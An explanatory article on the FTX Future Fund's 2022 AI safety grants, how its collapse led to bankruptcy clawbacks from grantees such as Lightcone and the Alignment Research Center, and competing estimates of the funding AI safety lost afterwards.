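# The FTX Future Fund's AI safety grants and the funding gap after its collapse

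## What the Future Fund was and how much it gave to AI safety

The FTX Future Fund was a philanthropic fund that made grants and investments in 2022 to improve humanity's long-term prospects. Its money came mainly from Sam Bankman-Fried, co-founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. It lasted less than nine months, from late February until FTX went bankrupt in November. One of its interests was AI safety, which included research, policy work and training meant to reduce severe risks from advanced artificial intelligence. The collapse left people in that field with grants that nobody was going to pay, and some of them worried they would have to return money they had already received.

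The fund was part of the FTX Foundation, which dates from February 2021 according to the EA Forum, the main discussion site of effective altruism. Effective altruism (EA) is a movement that tries to find and fund the most effective ways of doing good, and Bankman-Fried came to philanthropy through it. When Bankman-Fried was a student, the philosopher William MacAskill, one of the movement's founders, suggested that he could do more good by earning a fortune and giving it away than by working on animal welfare. A decade later, MacAskill was on the fund's team of four, with Leopold Aschenbrenner, Ketan Ramakrishnan and the chief executive, Nick Beckstead. Beckstead had previously worked at Open Philanthropy, the largest philanthropic funder of AI safety.

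In its launch announcement, the FTX Future Fund planned to distribute at least $100 million in 2022 and said it could in principle deploy up to $1 billion, depending on how many outstanding projects it found. The higher figure did not look absurd at the time, as Blockworks' *FTX Launches Philanthropic Fund With Plans To Deploy at Least $100M* put Bankman-Fried's wealth at $22.5 billion. But the fund had no endowment. Bankman-Fried told The New York Times in October 2022 that his giving was "more of a pay-as-we-go thing" because he was not liquid enough to endow anything, according to a November article reprinted by Khaleej Times. The same article lists the foundation's board members as Caroline Ellison, who headed Bankman-Fried's hedge fund Alameda Research, and two FTX executives, Gary Wang and Nishad Singh. All three were also major donors to the foundation, so the fund depended on the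 finances of the same group of colleagues who oversaw it.

### Three ways of giving money away

The staff treated 2022 as a test of grantmaking methods. They wanted to know whether a handful of people could give away very large sums both quickly and well.

The staff came to like regranting best, a method in which a funder gives chosen outsiders a budget and lets them recommend grants. FTX Future Fund's *Announcing the Future Fund's Regranting Program* (2022) describes a first cohort of 21 regrantors. By April there were more than 100, with budgets from $100,000 to a few million dollars, and the fund had set aside over $100 million for them to use in about six months. The staff checked each recommendation for possible harms and conflicts of interest, and usually answered within 72 hours. They hoped the regrantors would know of people and projects that the staff had never heard of. By June,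 more than half of the regrantors had made no grants, while a few had spent their whole budget and received more.

The open call gave applicants three weeks from 28 February. More than 1,700 applied, and the fund accepted 69 of them, or 4%. The staff found the process laborious and a little disappointing, since most of the good applications came from people already working on these problems or in the EA community.

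Staff-led grants were the conventional part of the work. Beckstead's team heard of something they thought was a good idea and funded it. These grants were few and large, and included $15 million to Longview Philanthropy, a grantmaker for longtermist causes (those concerned with humanity's long-run future); about $14 million to the Centre for Effective Altruism, which runs conferences and supports student groups; and a $10 million investment in a company developing a Covid-19 vaccine.

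In June 2022 the FTX Future Fund (2022) published its only detailed accounts, covering 262 grants and investments worth about $132 million. The table shows the fund's figures for artificial intelligence beside the totals for each channel. The percentages are based on the fund's rounded numbers, and the rows do not add up exactly because of that rounding.

| Channel | Grants and investments | Value | Of which AI | AI value | AI share of value |
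|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regranting | 168 | $31M | 60 | $11M | 35% |
| Open call | 69 | $26M–$27M | 15 | $5M | 19% |
| Staff-led | 25 | $73M | 1 | $5M | 7% |
| All | 262 | $132M | 76 | $20M | 15% |

### How large the AI share was

AI received 76 of the Future Fund's 262 grants, or 29%, more than any other area. By value it received 15%, which placed it third behind effective altruism itself ($34 million) and biological risk ($30 million). Accounts of the collapse often say that a large share of the fund's money went to AI safety, but this is a fairer description of the number of grants than of their value.

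The two percentages differ because the average AI grant was about $260,000, while the average grant to anything else was about $600,000. Most of this difference in size comes from the channels the grants went through. Regrantors favoured AI, but they had moved less than a quarter of the money by June. The staff had spent more than half of it and had made one AI grant. A researcher who got AI money from the fund that spring most likely got it on a regrantor's recommendation.

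Many of those grants were small. More than 20 students received between $3,000 and $20,000 each for summer research or study, mostly in AI safety, and Thomas Kwa received $37,500 for AI safety research. Ought received a $5 million regrant, one of the fund's largest, to build Elicit, a research assistant based on a language model. The fund counted this as safety work because it contributed to research on process-based systems, which people supervise by checking the steps of the reasoning instead of the final answer. If that approach scales, people could still check systems whose answers they can't judge directly.

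The fund's AI safety grants covered research, teaching and prizes. Lionel Levine, a mathematician at Cornell University, was to receive $1.5 million for theoretical work on alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals their designers intend. Up to $490,000 went to the ML Safety Scholars Program, a nine-week summer course in machine learning and safety for as many as 100 students. AI Impacts, a research group, was promised up to $250,000 to repeat a well-known 2016 survey in which AI researchers estimated when machines would outperform people. Another $50,000 was for prizes in a competition to detect trojans, hidden triggers that make a neural network suddenly change its behaviour. In September 2022 the fund announced its own prize contest on forecasts about AI, having planned to experiment with prizes since its launch.

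The June accounts stop five months before the fund collapsed, so they miss the summer's grants. Stephen McAleese later reviewed the grant databases of the main AI safety funders and estimated that the Future Fund gave about $32 million to AI safety between February and August 2022. He stopped at August because the bankruptcy put later payments at risk of being clawed back. Inside Philanthropy's *The Philanthropic Fallout from the Collapse of FTX and Sam Bankman-Fried* (2022) reports that the fund's website listed $160 million in total commitments as of 1 September. On these figures, AI safety's share was about a fifth.

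The $160 million total is uncertain. ChainCatcher's *The FTX charity fund Future Fund has committed over $210 million* (2022), a short item on a crypto news site, took the $160 million to cover only what the staff had committed, and added more than $50 million from regrantors. On that reading, AI safety's share drops back to 15%. The fund's June accounts give some support to the smaller total, since they mention about $25 million of grants likely to follow soon, which would bring June's $132 million close to $160 million. But ChainCatcher's separate figure for regrantors is too specific to ignore. If the total was $160 million, AI safety received $12 million of the $28 million added after June, which would be a sharp turn towards AI. If it was $210 million, AI safety's share barely changed. McAleese also used his own definition of AI safety, which may account for part of any apparent increase.

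A broader definition of AI safety could raise the share considerably, because the fund gave $34 million to effective altruism. Student groups, conferences and forums were among the main ways people came to AI safety. The fund's $2 million to Lightcone Infrastructure, for example, went partly to running LessWrong, a forum where much of the field's early discussion took place. Counting half of the effective altruism money as AI safety raises the June share from 15% to 28%. Counting all of it raises the share to 41%, but the conferences and student groups did not exist only to recruit people into AI safety.

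Other adjustments lower the figure. The fund's heading was "Artificial Intelligence", and although its launch announcement defined the interest as the safe development of AI, some grants were borderline. Elicit was a product for researchers as well as a safety project. A reader who does not accept the fund's argument for it would subtract $5 million from the AI total, which lowers the June share to about 11%. The Federation of American Scientists received $1 million for work on both high-skill immigration and AI policy, and it is unclear how much of that counts as AI safety.

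The larger deduction is for money that never arrived. The totals so far are commitments, and the fund paid some grants in instalments. Its $1 million grant to the Federation of American Scientists, for example, was to cover three years. According to the Khaleej Times article, the FTX Foundation said in October 2022 that it had given away $140 million, including $90 million through the Future Fund, but it was unclear how much of the money had reached recipients. If AI safety received the same 15% to 20% share of the $90 million as it did of the commitments, its part was $14 million to $18 million, roughly half of McAleese's figure. This is only a rough estimate, because nobody has published the payments by area, but it suggests that the $32 million is what the field had been promised by August rather than what it had received.

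AI safety made up a substantial minority of the Future Fund's commitments, somewhere between a seventh and a fifth on the narrower definitions. It looked bigger from inside the field because there were so many grants.

### The $530 million figure

The New York Times' *How the Collapse of Sam Bankman-Fried’s Crypto Empire Has Disrupted A.I* (2022) reported that Bankman-Fried and his colleagues had spent more than $530 million to counter what they saw as the dangers of AI. That is four times what the Future Fund had committed to all causes by June.

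*Cryptocurrency Unsafe for AI*, a summary of the Times report from December 2022, breaks down the total, which covers money given or promised to more than 70 AI-related organisations. Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, accounts for $500 million. The Future Fund's AI safety grants account for about $30 million, which is close to McAleese's count and includes $1.25 million for the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that studies how to keep AI systems from acting against human interests.

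FTX spent the $500 million on shares in Anthropic. Harrison Dupré pointed out in *FTX Made a Very Smart Investment* that the stake might help repay FTX's customers, and in 2024 the managers of the bankrupt companies agreed to sell most of it for $884 million (Sigalos, 2024, *FTX estate selling majority stake in AI startup Anthropic for $884 million*). A grant to a university or a nonprofit leaves no such asset to sell. The Future Fund also made some investments, such as $1 million in the prediction-market company Manifold Markets, but the Anthropic money was never part of its budget. Researchers could not apply for that money, and its disappearance from the philanthropic total did not close any programme.

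About 94% of the $530 million went to buying shares in Anthropic and should be excluded from any estimate of what AI safety grantees lost in November 2022. Whether the purchase counted as spending on AI safety is a separate question. Anthropic presented itself as a safety-minded laboratory, and Bankman-Fried's circle may well have seen the purchase as safety spending.

### November 2022

FTX collapsed in about a week. Early in November, the cryptocurrency news site CoinDesk reported on the ties between FTX and Alameda Research. Customers began to withdraw their deposits, and FTX could not pay them because it had already spent, invested or given away much of the money.

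On Thursday 10 November the Future Fund's team, by then five people, resigned in an open letter. Reynolds (2022) reported the resignations the next morning in *Team behind Sam Bankman-Fried’s charity FTX Future Fund have quit*. The Block's *FTX Foundation's Future Fund team resigns, condemns exchange's behavior* quotes the team as "unable to perform our work or process grants" and as having fundamental questions about the legitimacy of the business that had financed them. The team wrote that there were likely to be "many committed grants that the Future Fund will be unable to honor", but gave no figure. Fortune (2022) reported this as most of the fund's current grants, which is more than the letter claimed. Nobody was left to process payments, and grantees waiting for a second instalment had no office to ask.

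Universities were among those waiting. In a news summary on the bankruptcy, ABI counted at least 20 researchers at leading universities who had Future Fund grants of more than $100,000 each. It put the total for university-linked projects on all subjects at more than $13 million.

On Friday 11 November, FTX and its affiliates filed for Chapter 11 bankruptcy in the United States, in which a court protects a company from its creditors while its managers reorganise it or sell its assets.

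## What grantees had to give back

Grantees who had already received their money also risked having to return it. When a company goes bankrupt in the United States, its managers can recover some of the payments it made beforehand and divide the money among its creditors, a process called a clawback. FTX's creditors were mainly its customers, and the FTX estate (the bankrupt companies under court supervision) was collecting assets to repay them.

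Open Philanthropy's managing counsel received many questions in the first few days and responded by publishing *Thoughts on legal concerns surrounding the FTX situation* (2022), which warned grantees to expect a process lasting years. Some grantees did not know whether they could pay their rent.

### How a clawback works

The simpler kind of clawback is for a "preference". The U.S. Code (2024) lets an estate recover a payment to a creditor if the payment was for an existing debt, the company was insolvent when it paid, and it paid within 90 days before the bankruptcy filing. This stops a failing company from choosing which creditors get their money. Cooley's *Bankruptcy Preferences FAQ* notes that cash on delivery does not count, because the debt must be older than the payment. FTX filed on 11 November 2022, so its 90 days began in mid-August.

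This rule is hard to apply to grants, because a gift does not pay off a debt. But if a grantee had a binding agreement, FTX owed it each instalment, and the estate could argue that each payment settled an existing debt.

An estate can also try to recover fraudulent transfers going back two years, or longer under some state laws, even if the recipient did nothing wrong. Under the U.S. Code's *Fraudulent transfers and obligations*, the estate can show either that the company paid with "actual intent to hinder, delay, or defraud" its creditors, or that it was insolvent and got less than reasonably equivalent value for its money. The second ground, called constructive fraud, is easier to prove. According to ABI's *The Trustees Power to Avoid Fraudulent Transfers*, the estate needs clear and convincing evidence of intent, but only has to show that everything else is more likely than not.

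Constructive fraud is a serious problem for charities. A shop that sold FTX $100,000 of computers gave it something that creditors could later sell, but a charity that spent $100,000 of FTX's money on research gave it nothing that could go to customers, even if the research did a lot of good. According to SBLI, a recipient who acted in good faith can keep a transfer only to the extent of the value it gave in return, and for most grantees that was close to zero. Some people on the EA Forum suggested that FTX had bought itself a better reputation, but an estate can't distribute that to creditors.

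In 1998, Congress protected some donations to charity from claims of constructive fraud, but the U.S. Code limits this protection to gifts from "a natural person", which excludes gifts from a company.

The estate had two years from the filing to sue, so its deadline was November 2024.

### A worked example

In an invented case, the Future Fund promises a small AI safety group $300,000 in June 2022. It pays $100,000 in July and $100,000 in September, and the last $100,000 is due in December. The group hires two researchers and spends the money as it arrives.

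The July payment was made too early to be recovered as a preference, but it is well within the two-year limit for fraudulent transfers. If the estate can show that FTX was already insolvent in July, the group has little defence, because FTX got nothing in return. The group could have to repay all $100,000, even though it has spent the money.

The estate can bring either kind of claim over the September payment. If the June promise was binding, FTX owed the group this money and paid an old debt within the 90 days before its bankruptcy. That makes the estate's case easier, because courts presume that a company was insolvent during that period. If the promise was not binding, the payment was a gift, and the estate can treat it like the one in July. The estate can collect the $100,000 only once in either case.

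The December payment never arrives, so none of it can be clawed back. If the agreement was binding, the group can file a claim for the $100,000 as an unsecured creditor, though in November 2022 nobody knew whether such creditors would get anything. In the worst case, the group has to repay $200,000 and is also short the $100,000 it had budgeted.

It was unclear in 2022 how likely this was. Open Philanthropy's counsel thought the estate would probably ask grantees to return payments made since August. One commenter had spoken to lawyers who seemed to think preference claims were very unlikely to apply to Future Fund grantees. These views are compatible, because a demand letter costs little and the estate could send one without expecting to win in court.

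### What the estate collected

The best overall figures come from the FTX Examiner (2024), Robert Cleary, whom the bankruptcy court appointed to review the investigations into FTX. The estate's lawyers gave him a list of more than 1,200 charitable donations. Working down from the largest, they had contacted over 300 nonprofits, which together had received more than $200 million. By the spring of 2024 they had collected about $70 million, roughly a third of that money, from more than 50 nonprofits (about one in six) without going to court.

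These totals cover all causes and the whole FTX group, so the AI safety share can't be worked out from them. They also exclude anything the estate recovered through lawsuits. For example, the estate sued Nick Beckstead, the FTX Foundation and others over $71 million that went to life-sciences companies, and by May 2024 it had settled with every defendant except Bankman-Fried.

The estate's lawyers decided not to pursue the smallest donations, since the cost would probably exceed anything they recovered. Senior lawyers on the case charged about $2,000 an hour, so a $20,000 student grant would have paid for about ten hours of their time. The decision was good news for many of the people the Future Fund had paid to study AI safety, but it came late, and nobody outside the estate knew the cutoff. Open Philanthropy's lawyer, who posts on the EA Forum as Molly, knew of many grantees who had been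 given less than $50,000 and had already received clawback letters.

The estate does not seem to have published a later total for charities. The Defiant's *FTX Debtors Retrieve $14.5M of Political Donations* reports on a December 2024 filing, but the $14.5 million came from political groups.

### Four organisations

The table shows what four organisations involved in AI safety received and returned. They were large enough to attract the estate's attention, so they are not typical of the fund's grantees.

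| Organisation | Received from FTX in 2022 | Returned | Share returned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effective Ventures | $26.8M | $26.8M | 100% |
| Center for AI Safety | At least $6.5M | Not public | Not public |
| Lightcone Infrastructure | About $4M in grants, by its own count | $1.7M | About 40% |
| Alignment Research Center | $1.25M | $1.25M, less costs | Nearly 100% |

Effective Ventures, a pair of charities, one American and one British, was the legal home of several effective altruism organisations, including the Centre for Effective Altruism and the careers charity 80,000 Hours. In late 2023 it announced that the two charities had paid the estate $26,786,503, equal to everything they had received from FTX and its foundation in 2022. This settlement probably accounts for nearly two-fifths of the examiner's $70 million.

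The American charity paid about $22.5 million of this. In return, the estate gave up its claim to about $2.7 million paid in 2018 and 2019. In an EA Forum thread that Habryka started, the commenter Jason thought Effective Ventures most likely concluded that it had no workable defence for the 2022 money. The older payments were easier to defend because most of that money arrived more than four years before the bankruptcy, and it was less clear that Bankman-Fried's companies were insolvent then.

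Effective Ventures paid the settlement partly with FTX money it still had and partly with money from donors who knew about the settlement and supported it. The Long-Term Future Fund, which makes small grants for AI safety and other longtermist work, was then part of Effective Ventures. About $750,000 of the FTX money had been meant for the fund, but its ordinary donors did not have to cover the repayment. The estate's lawyers told the court that suing the many smaller groups that had received money through Effective Ventures would have been uneconomical.

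In October 2023, the FTX estate asked the court for permission to demand records from the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy nonprofit in San Francisco, according to Bloomberg Law's *FTX Moves to Subpoena AI Safety Group for Donation Information* (2023). FTX had sent the centre at least $6.5 million in 2022, equal to about a fifth of Stephen McAleese's estimate of the Future Fund's total AI safety grants. PYMNTS's *FTX Seeks Answers on Sam Bankman-Fried’s Payment to AI Nonprofit* adds that the two sides had already failed to reach an agreement in August and October.

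The outcome does not seem to be public. A subpoena request is only a way to get information, so it does not show that the centre owed the money or later paid it. The estate had until November 2024 to sue or settle, unless the centre agreed to give it more time.

Lightcone Infrastructure, which runs LessWrong, is the best documented case because its head, Oliver Habryka, answered questions about it in public. When Lightcone received the grants, it was a project of the Center for Applied Rationality, a nonprofit that teaches reasoning skills, and had no separate legal existence. The center received and held the money as Lightcone's fiscal sponsor. PacerMonitor's *FTX Trading Ltd. et al v. Center for Applied Rationality et al* (2024) shows that the estate sued both organizations for fraudulent transfers on 13 May 2024.

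The size of the claim depends on how one counts a $1 million deposit. Protos' *FTX chasing $5M spent on ‘right-wing’ conference venue* (2024) describes a $2 million grant in March 2022 and 14 transfers worth $2.9 million by October, plus the deposit. Habryka put the grants at about $4 million and counted the deposit as part of the $5 million the estate wanted.

FTX had put down the deposit for a hotel in Berkeley that Lightcone turned into a conference venue. Habryka said the sale closed on 4 November 2022 and the deposit was due back to FTX just as FTX collapsed. The company holding the deposit could not find anyone at FTX to take it. The estate's filings called the deposit a loan that Lightcone had not repaid, but Habryka said Lightcone had never had the money.

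By the time of the bankruptcy, Lightcone had spent almost all of the grants on shared offices, LessWrong and a related forum for alignment research. It ran out of money in early 2023 and asked Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, a longtermist grantmaker financed mainly by Jaan Tallinn, to help it repay FTX. Open Philanthropy declined. Lightcone then offered the FTX estate about $700,000, most of what it had, and the estate rejected the offer without making a counter-offer.

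This account did not entirely satisfy critics on the EA Forum. One calculated that the offer came to about 17.5 cents on the dollar, and argued that Lightcone's lack of money was no reason for the estate to drop its claims against the sponsor as well. Others asked why Lightcone had ignored the estate's messages for months in 2023. Habryka admitted that it had ignored some of them. He said that every lawyer he consulted had told him to wait, and that he now thought the advice was a mistake.

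Lightcone settled the estate's lawsuit before the end of 2024 for $1.7 million, which was $1 million more than it had offered. It also spent roughly $600,000 on legal fees, about 15% of what it had received. Tallinn and the organisation behind the Survival and Flourishing Fund supplied the $1.7 million, most of it as an advance. Tallinn is to withhold half of any future donations to Lightcone until the withheld amount reaches $1.29 million. Lightcone is therefore repaying a large part of its 2022 grants out of money that would have paid for later work.

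The Alignment Research Center (ARC) had the easiest decision, because it still had most of its $1.25 million grant and other supporters were happy to fill the gap. In *Funding from FTX* (2022), ARC announced that the money belonged to FTX's customers or creditors "morally (if not legally)", and that it would set the money aside until it could return it responsibly. In 2024 it reported that it had returned the grant, less its legal and administrative costs.

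### After the deadline

White, in *Not just one bad apple*, counts more than thirty suits that the estate filed within a few days in November 2024, in the last weeks before its filing deadline. Several were against nonprofits, but the ones White describes were political groups, such as One Nation, which had received $15.5 million. Suits filed before the deadline could continue into 2025 and 2026, but no AI safety grantee is known to be among the defendants.

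The danger had passed for almost everyone else. In January 2025, Molly posted *The FTX bankruptcy statute of limitations has expired*, explaining that grantees should be safe if the estate had not sued them and they had not signed an agreement to extend the deadline. This was less clear for grantees outside the United States. One in New Zealand noted that the limit there was six years, but did not expect the estate to hire New Zealand lawyers over a small grant.

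### Whether grantees should have returned the money anyway

The moral case for returning unspent money is fairly simple. FTX had taken the money from its customers, and prosecutors at Bankman-Fried's trial presented evidence that customer deposits had funded donations. Someone who learns that a gift was stolen should return it, even if they accepted it innocently. ABI noted that some university researchers tried to return the money before anyone could order them to.

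Nobody expected FTX's cleaners to return their wages, although these came from the same money as the grants. But the cleaners had worked for FTX in exchange, whereas grantees had received a gift, so the comparison is a weak objection to returning grants. This moral argument is close to the legal one about equivalent value.

It is harder to say what a grantee owed after spending the money in good faith. A commenter on *FTX, golden geese and the widow's mite*, an essay about what to do with $6,000 of unspent grant money, imagined a fraudster who gives $500,000 to a cancer charity. The charity spends it on cancer research, its only purpose. If it later has to repay the $500,000, it still has the research, so it ends up roughly where it would have been without the gift. The commenter thought repayment would be much harder on an individual worker, who would be left out of pocket.

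This argument works well for a charity with reserves and willing donors, but it assumes that the charity would have chosen to do the work with its own money. The Alignment Research Center said the question was more complex for organisations that had spent FTX's money on projects they would not otherwise have started. To return the money, such an organisation has to cut something it considers more important or ask new donors to pay for old work. Many of the Future Fund's AI grantees were students and independent researchers living on their grants, so their position was closer to the worker's than to the charity's.

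Habryka thought the law was unfair to nonprofits, and suggested extending the 1998 protection to gifts from companies and foundations. Jason replied that this would not have helped Lightcone, because the protection does not apply when the donor intended to defraud creditors. Nor would a shorter look-back period have helped unless it was very short, as Lightcone had received all its money within about seven months. A shorter period would also encourage the owners of a failing company to give its money to their favourite charities instead of paying its debts. Jason's underlying point was that charities had at least got some good work out of the money, while the victims had got nothing.

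The estate's outlook had improved by 2024, when it expected to have as much as $16.3 billion to distribute against about $11 billion in debts to customers and other non-governmental creditors. Most customers could expect about 118% of what their accounts had been worth on the day of the bankruptcy. Fortune (2025) attributes the improvement to rediscovered assets, a recovery in cryptocurrency prices, and more than $880 million from the Anthropic shares. Those shares brought in about twelve times what the estate had collected from charities.

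Some grantees could reasonably see this as a reason to keep the money. The $70 million from charities was less than half a percent of what the estate had to distribute, so it made almost no difference to customers, but it mattered a lot to some of the nonprofits. The Alignment Research Center had said in 2022 that it might reconsider if customers unexpectedly got everything back, but it still returned the grant.

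But the 118% was worth less to many customers than it sounds, because the estate valued accounts at the prices of 11 November 2022, when cryptocurrency prices were low. Someone who had held a bitcoin got its dollar value on that day and missed the later rise. The recovery also owed a lot to luck. Judge Lewis Kaplan, who presided over Bankman-Fried's trial, rejected the idea that it excused him, comparing him to a thief who gambles the loot and wins. Kaplan was talking about Bankman-Fried's guilt, and grantees had not robbed anyone, but the comparison suggests that whether a gift was rightfully theirs shouldn't depend on the price of bitcoin.

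Most grantees also had to decide before the good outcome was known. In 2022 and 2023 the estate's advisers expected to repay only part of what customers had lost, so grantees had a strong reason to hold any unspent money for them. That reason was weaker by 2025, when the estate could no longer sue and customers were getting their payments. At that point one small grantee split the whole grant between GiveDirectly, which sends cash to poor households, and a fund for the charities that the evaluator GiveWell rates highest.

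## How much funding was lost: the competing estimates

Most of the field worried more about losing future funding than about clawbacks of money grantees had already received. Estimates of the lost funding range from tens of millions of dollars in total to several hundred million a year. Some grantmakers thought money wasn't the main shortage.

### What the fund had promised

The lowest estimate, about $32 million, comes from Stephen McAleese's *An overview of the AI safety funding situation* (2023) and counts what the Future Fund had committed to AI safety by August 2022. The overview also gives 2022 AI safety funding from the other main funders connected to effective altruism, with about $73 million from Open Philanthropy, $7 million from the Survival and Flourishing Fund and $5 million from the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF). The Future Fund therefore accounted for more than a quarter of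 the four funders' total that year, after only about five months of grantmaking.

This estimate rests on actual grants to named people, so it doesn't require guessing what Bankman-Fried would have done in 2025. But it counts as lost even money that grantees received and kept, such as $10,000 paid to a student in May for a summer of studying AI safety. If about half of the $32 million had reached grantees, as the fund's overall payments suggest, the immediate loss was roughly $16 million, plus whatever grantees later gave back.

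An unpaid grant also does not always mean abandoned work. The news organisation ProPublica had received the first part of a $5 million grant from another of Bankman-Fried's philanthropies when it learned that the payments due in 2023 and 2024 were on hold. ProPublica's leaders told staff that they would find the money elsewhere, according to Fortune. A small AI safety group was less likely to be able to replace a lost grant.

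The $32 million is also too low because the fund had no plan to stop in August. At the same pace, it would have given AI safety about $77 million in a full year, slightly more than Open Philanthropy gave in 2022. Regrantors also had about $69 million left to spend in June. If 35% of that had gone to AI safety, the same share as of the money they had already used, it would have added another $24 million. That figure may be too high, since many regrantors had not yet made a grant.

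### What people had expected

Vilhelm Skoglund and Jona Glade, who surveyed EA funding in 2023, gave a much larger figure. They thought that, because of the collapse, funding over the coming years would average several hundred million dollars a year less than they had expected a year earlier. They did not show a calculation, but they cited the fund's June accounts, which they took to cover roughly five months. Annualized, the totals in those accounts come to $317 million, or $377 million including the grants the fund was about to make.

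According to Inside Philanthropy's *FTX Collapsed and Sam Bankman-Fried’s Wealth Vaporized. Where Does Effective Altruism Stand?* (2022), MacAskill wrote in May 2022 about donors eventually giving $2 billion a year to effective altruist causes. Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, had estimated actual giving at $420 million a year in 2021. In mid-2022 the $2 billion forecast still looked cautious beside the $1 billion that the Future Fund had said it could deploy that year. Forbes put Bankman-Fried's wealth at $24 billion, about half of the nearly $50 billion that *Overall Open Philanthropy funding* gives as the peak of all money committed to effective altruism.

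One objection is that the money never existed. Bankman-Fried's fortune depended on a fraud, and anyone who had seen FTX's accounts in 2022 would have forecast far less funding. Someone who learns that a promised inheritance doesn't exist is no poorer than before the promise. On this view, the collapse corrected a mistake about how much money the field had, and calling it a loss of several hundred million dollars a year makes the same mistake again.

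An estimate that counts only the Future Fund's past grants leaves out the commitments people made in expectation of future ones. In 2022, people started organisations and changed careers partly because they expected the Fund to provide more funding when their first grants ran out. Although that money never existed, they still needed salaries in 2023. One commenter on a later LessWrong discussion of the shortage thought that FTX's money, and the promise of more, had made the field grow quickly.

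Skoglund and Glade counted all longtermist funding, including biosecurity and building the EA community, so their figure is not an estimate of what AI safety lost. They also called their survey a set of hot takes and warned that published totals might not capture what people care about, partly because funders account for multi-year grants in different ways.

### What other funders turned down

The loss also affected the decisions of surviving funders. Within days of the collapse, Holden Karnofsky, then one of Open Philanthropy's two chief executives, announced a pause on most new longtermist commitments, which covered AI risk, biosecurity and community building. Karnofsky reasoned that if the Future Fund's grantees now applied to Open Philanthropy, it would have more proposals to choose from and would have to reject a larger share. Open Philanthropy kept its existing commitments and made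 some urgent or small grants while it worked out a new funding bar, the lowest expected value per dollar at which it would make a grant.

During the pause, which lasted until around the end of the year, the staff ranked nearly all the longtermist grants Open Philanthropy had made over the previous 18 months, along with some made by funders associated with FTX. They ranked one grant above another if they would choose it when they could make only one of the two. They relied on rough estimates of impact and a good deal of intuition. Sometimes they ranked parts of a grant separately, because a project's first million dollars may do much more good than its second.

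They then worked out how much Open Philanthropy could spend each year if its longtermist money was to last 20 to 50 years. They divided the ranked list into tiers, with tier 1 the best, and looked at the cost of funding everything down to each tier. The new guidance was to fund tiers 1 to 4. Tier 5 grants could go ahead under certain conditions, such as taking little time to investigate.

By value, about 40% of Open Philanthropy's own longtermist grants from those 18 months would have reached tier 4, and about 70% tier 5. Karnofsky's best single estimate was that 55% would have qualified for funding under the new rules.

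Open Philanthropy expected its total longtermist giving to stay flat or rise, so the 45% figure does not mean that it planned to cut that giving by 45%. A hypothetical example shows how a funder can raise its bar without spending much less. The funder gives $100 million under its old bar, and $55 million of those grants would pass the new one. The next year, the pool of proposals that would have met the old bar grows to $180 million because another funder has closed and the field has expanded. If 55% of that pool passes the new bar, the funder gives $99 million, almost as much as before, but turns away $81 million of work that it would once have supported.

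A comparison of yearly totals would not show that $81 million, so it is useful to look at the bar for funding. The Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) also raised its bar, because there was less money for longtermist projects overall. It calculated that 28% of the grants it had made earlier in 2022 would have failed the new standard (Long-Term Future Fund, 2023). This is a percentage of grants, while Open Philanthropy's figures are in dollars, so comparing them does not show which funder raised its bar more.

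It is hard to tell how much of this was due to FTX. One of the two other reasons Karnofsky gave for raising the bar was the fall in the stock market, particularly in shares of Meta, the source of Dustin Moskovitz's fortune. The fall had reduced Open Philanthropy's capital, but outsiders could not tell by how much. Moskovitz said that Bloomberg's estimate of his wealth was roughly right apart from about $3 billion held in foundations, while Forbes's estimate was about half of Bloomberg's. Karnofsky added that Meta made up less of the portfolio than some people assumed.

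The other reason for the higher bar was that the longtermist community and Open Philanthropy's own spending were both growing. A funder that receives more good proposals should become choosier even if no funding has been lost. But FTX had helped to produce that growth, so its collapse raised the bar both by removing a funder and by leaving behind applicants FTX had drawn in. Karnofsky did not say how much each cause contributed, and Open Philanthropy did not publish its ranking, although several grantees said they would be happy for people to see their tiers. The 55% figure also covers all longtermist work, and outsiders cannot tell whether AI safety grants did better or worse than the rest.

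People on the EA Forum disagreed about whether a higher funding bar was the right response. Some thought Open Philanthropy should spend considerably more for a year or so. They argued that good projects had lost their funding for reasons unrelated to their quality, and that Beckstead's team could say which of its grants it believed in most. Others replied that FTX had funded projects quickly and generously, so some did not deserve a rescue. One suggested giving the people on those projects three months of funding to help them move on. If these critics were right, the dollar figures overstate how much of value the field lost.

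### Money or staff

By September 2023, a staff shortage at Open Philanthropy had emerged as a rival explanation for why AI safety researchers were struggling to get grants. Ajeya Cotra, who ran its grantmaking for technical AI safety research, said that AI safety was a top priority and that Open Philanthropy wanted to spend more on it. But all its teams working on AI were short of staff, and Cotra was the only person there who focused mainly on technical research.

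Cotra began making grants in November 2022, the month FTX collapsed, and spent the first few months working full-time on applicants the collapse had affected, most of them academics. After that, renewals and referrals took up much of the time. Cotra avoided an open call for proposals because nobody would have been able to read them. New organisations were harder to fund because they took longer to assess and Open Philanthropy set a higher bar for them than for, say, paying the same person to train.

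Open Philanthropy made a similar case when it was recruiting that year. It argued that if a grantmaker discovers that a $200,000 grant would achieve nothing, when it had looked about as good as the last dollar the funder would spend, stopping it is worth as much as a new $200,000 donation. It thought this sort of work had probably brought a better financial return than most earning to give (taking a well-paid job in order to donate).

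Even if staff were the limit on grantmaking, losing FTX's money could still have mattered a lot, because the Future Fund's regrantors had in a sense been extra staff. When the fund closed, the field lost their judgment along with the money, and more applicants waited for a few overworked grantmakers at Open Philanthropy.

In *Alignment grantmaking is funding limited right now* (July 2023), the alignment researcher John Wentworth wrote that grantmakers had become short of money within the past month or two. For years before that, he recalled, they had complained of too few promising people and projects, and had usually had money left over. Wentworth was not a grantmaker and was mostly relaying what grantmakers had said in conversation.

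Lightspeed Grants, a new programme financed mainly by Jaan Tallinn, had $5 million to distribute in its first round, about 3% of the roughly $150 million that some 600 applicants requested. Requests are a poor guide to need, since many of the proposals may have been weak, but Wentworth had heard that far more of them looked promising than the programme could fund.

The best figures for a shortage of money come from the LTFF. EA Funds, which runs it, at first put the gap at $1 million a month. In September, after an appeal to donors, Linchuan Zhang, a fund manager who posts as Linch (2023), put it at $450,000 a month. The LTFF wanted to spend $1 million a month on grants that met its new, higher bar. Donors had given or firmly promised about $1.1 million, and Open Philanthropy was adding two dollars for each of theirs. The resulting $3.3 million would fund about $550,000 of grants a month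 for six months.

Zhang no longer considered the fund very short of money, though it could still put more to good use. Before the appeal succeeded, Lawrence Chan had assessed a batch of AI safety applications for the LTFF and wanted to fund between a third and a half of them, much more than the fund could afford. Many of the applicants had just finished SERI MATS, a training programme for alignment researchers, and wanted to continue the work they had begun there.

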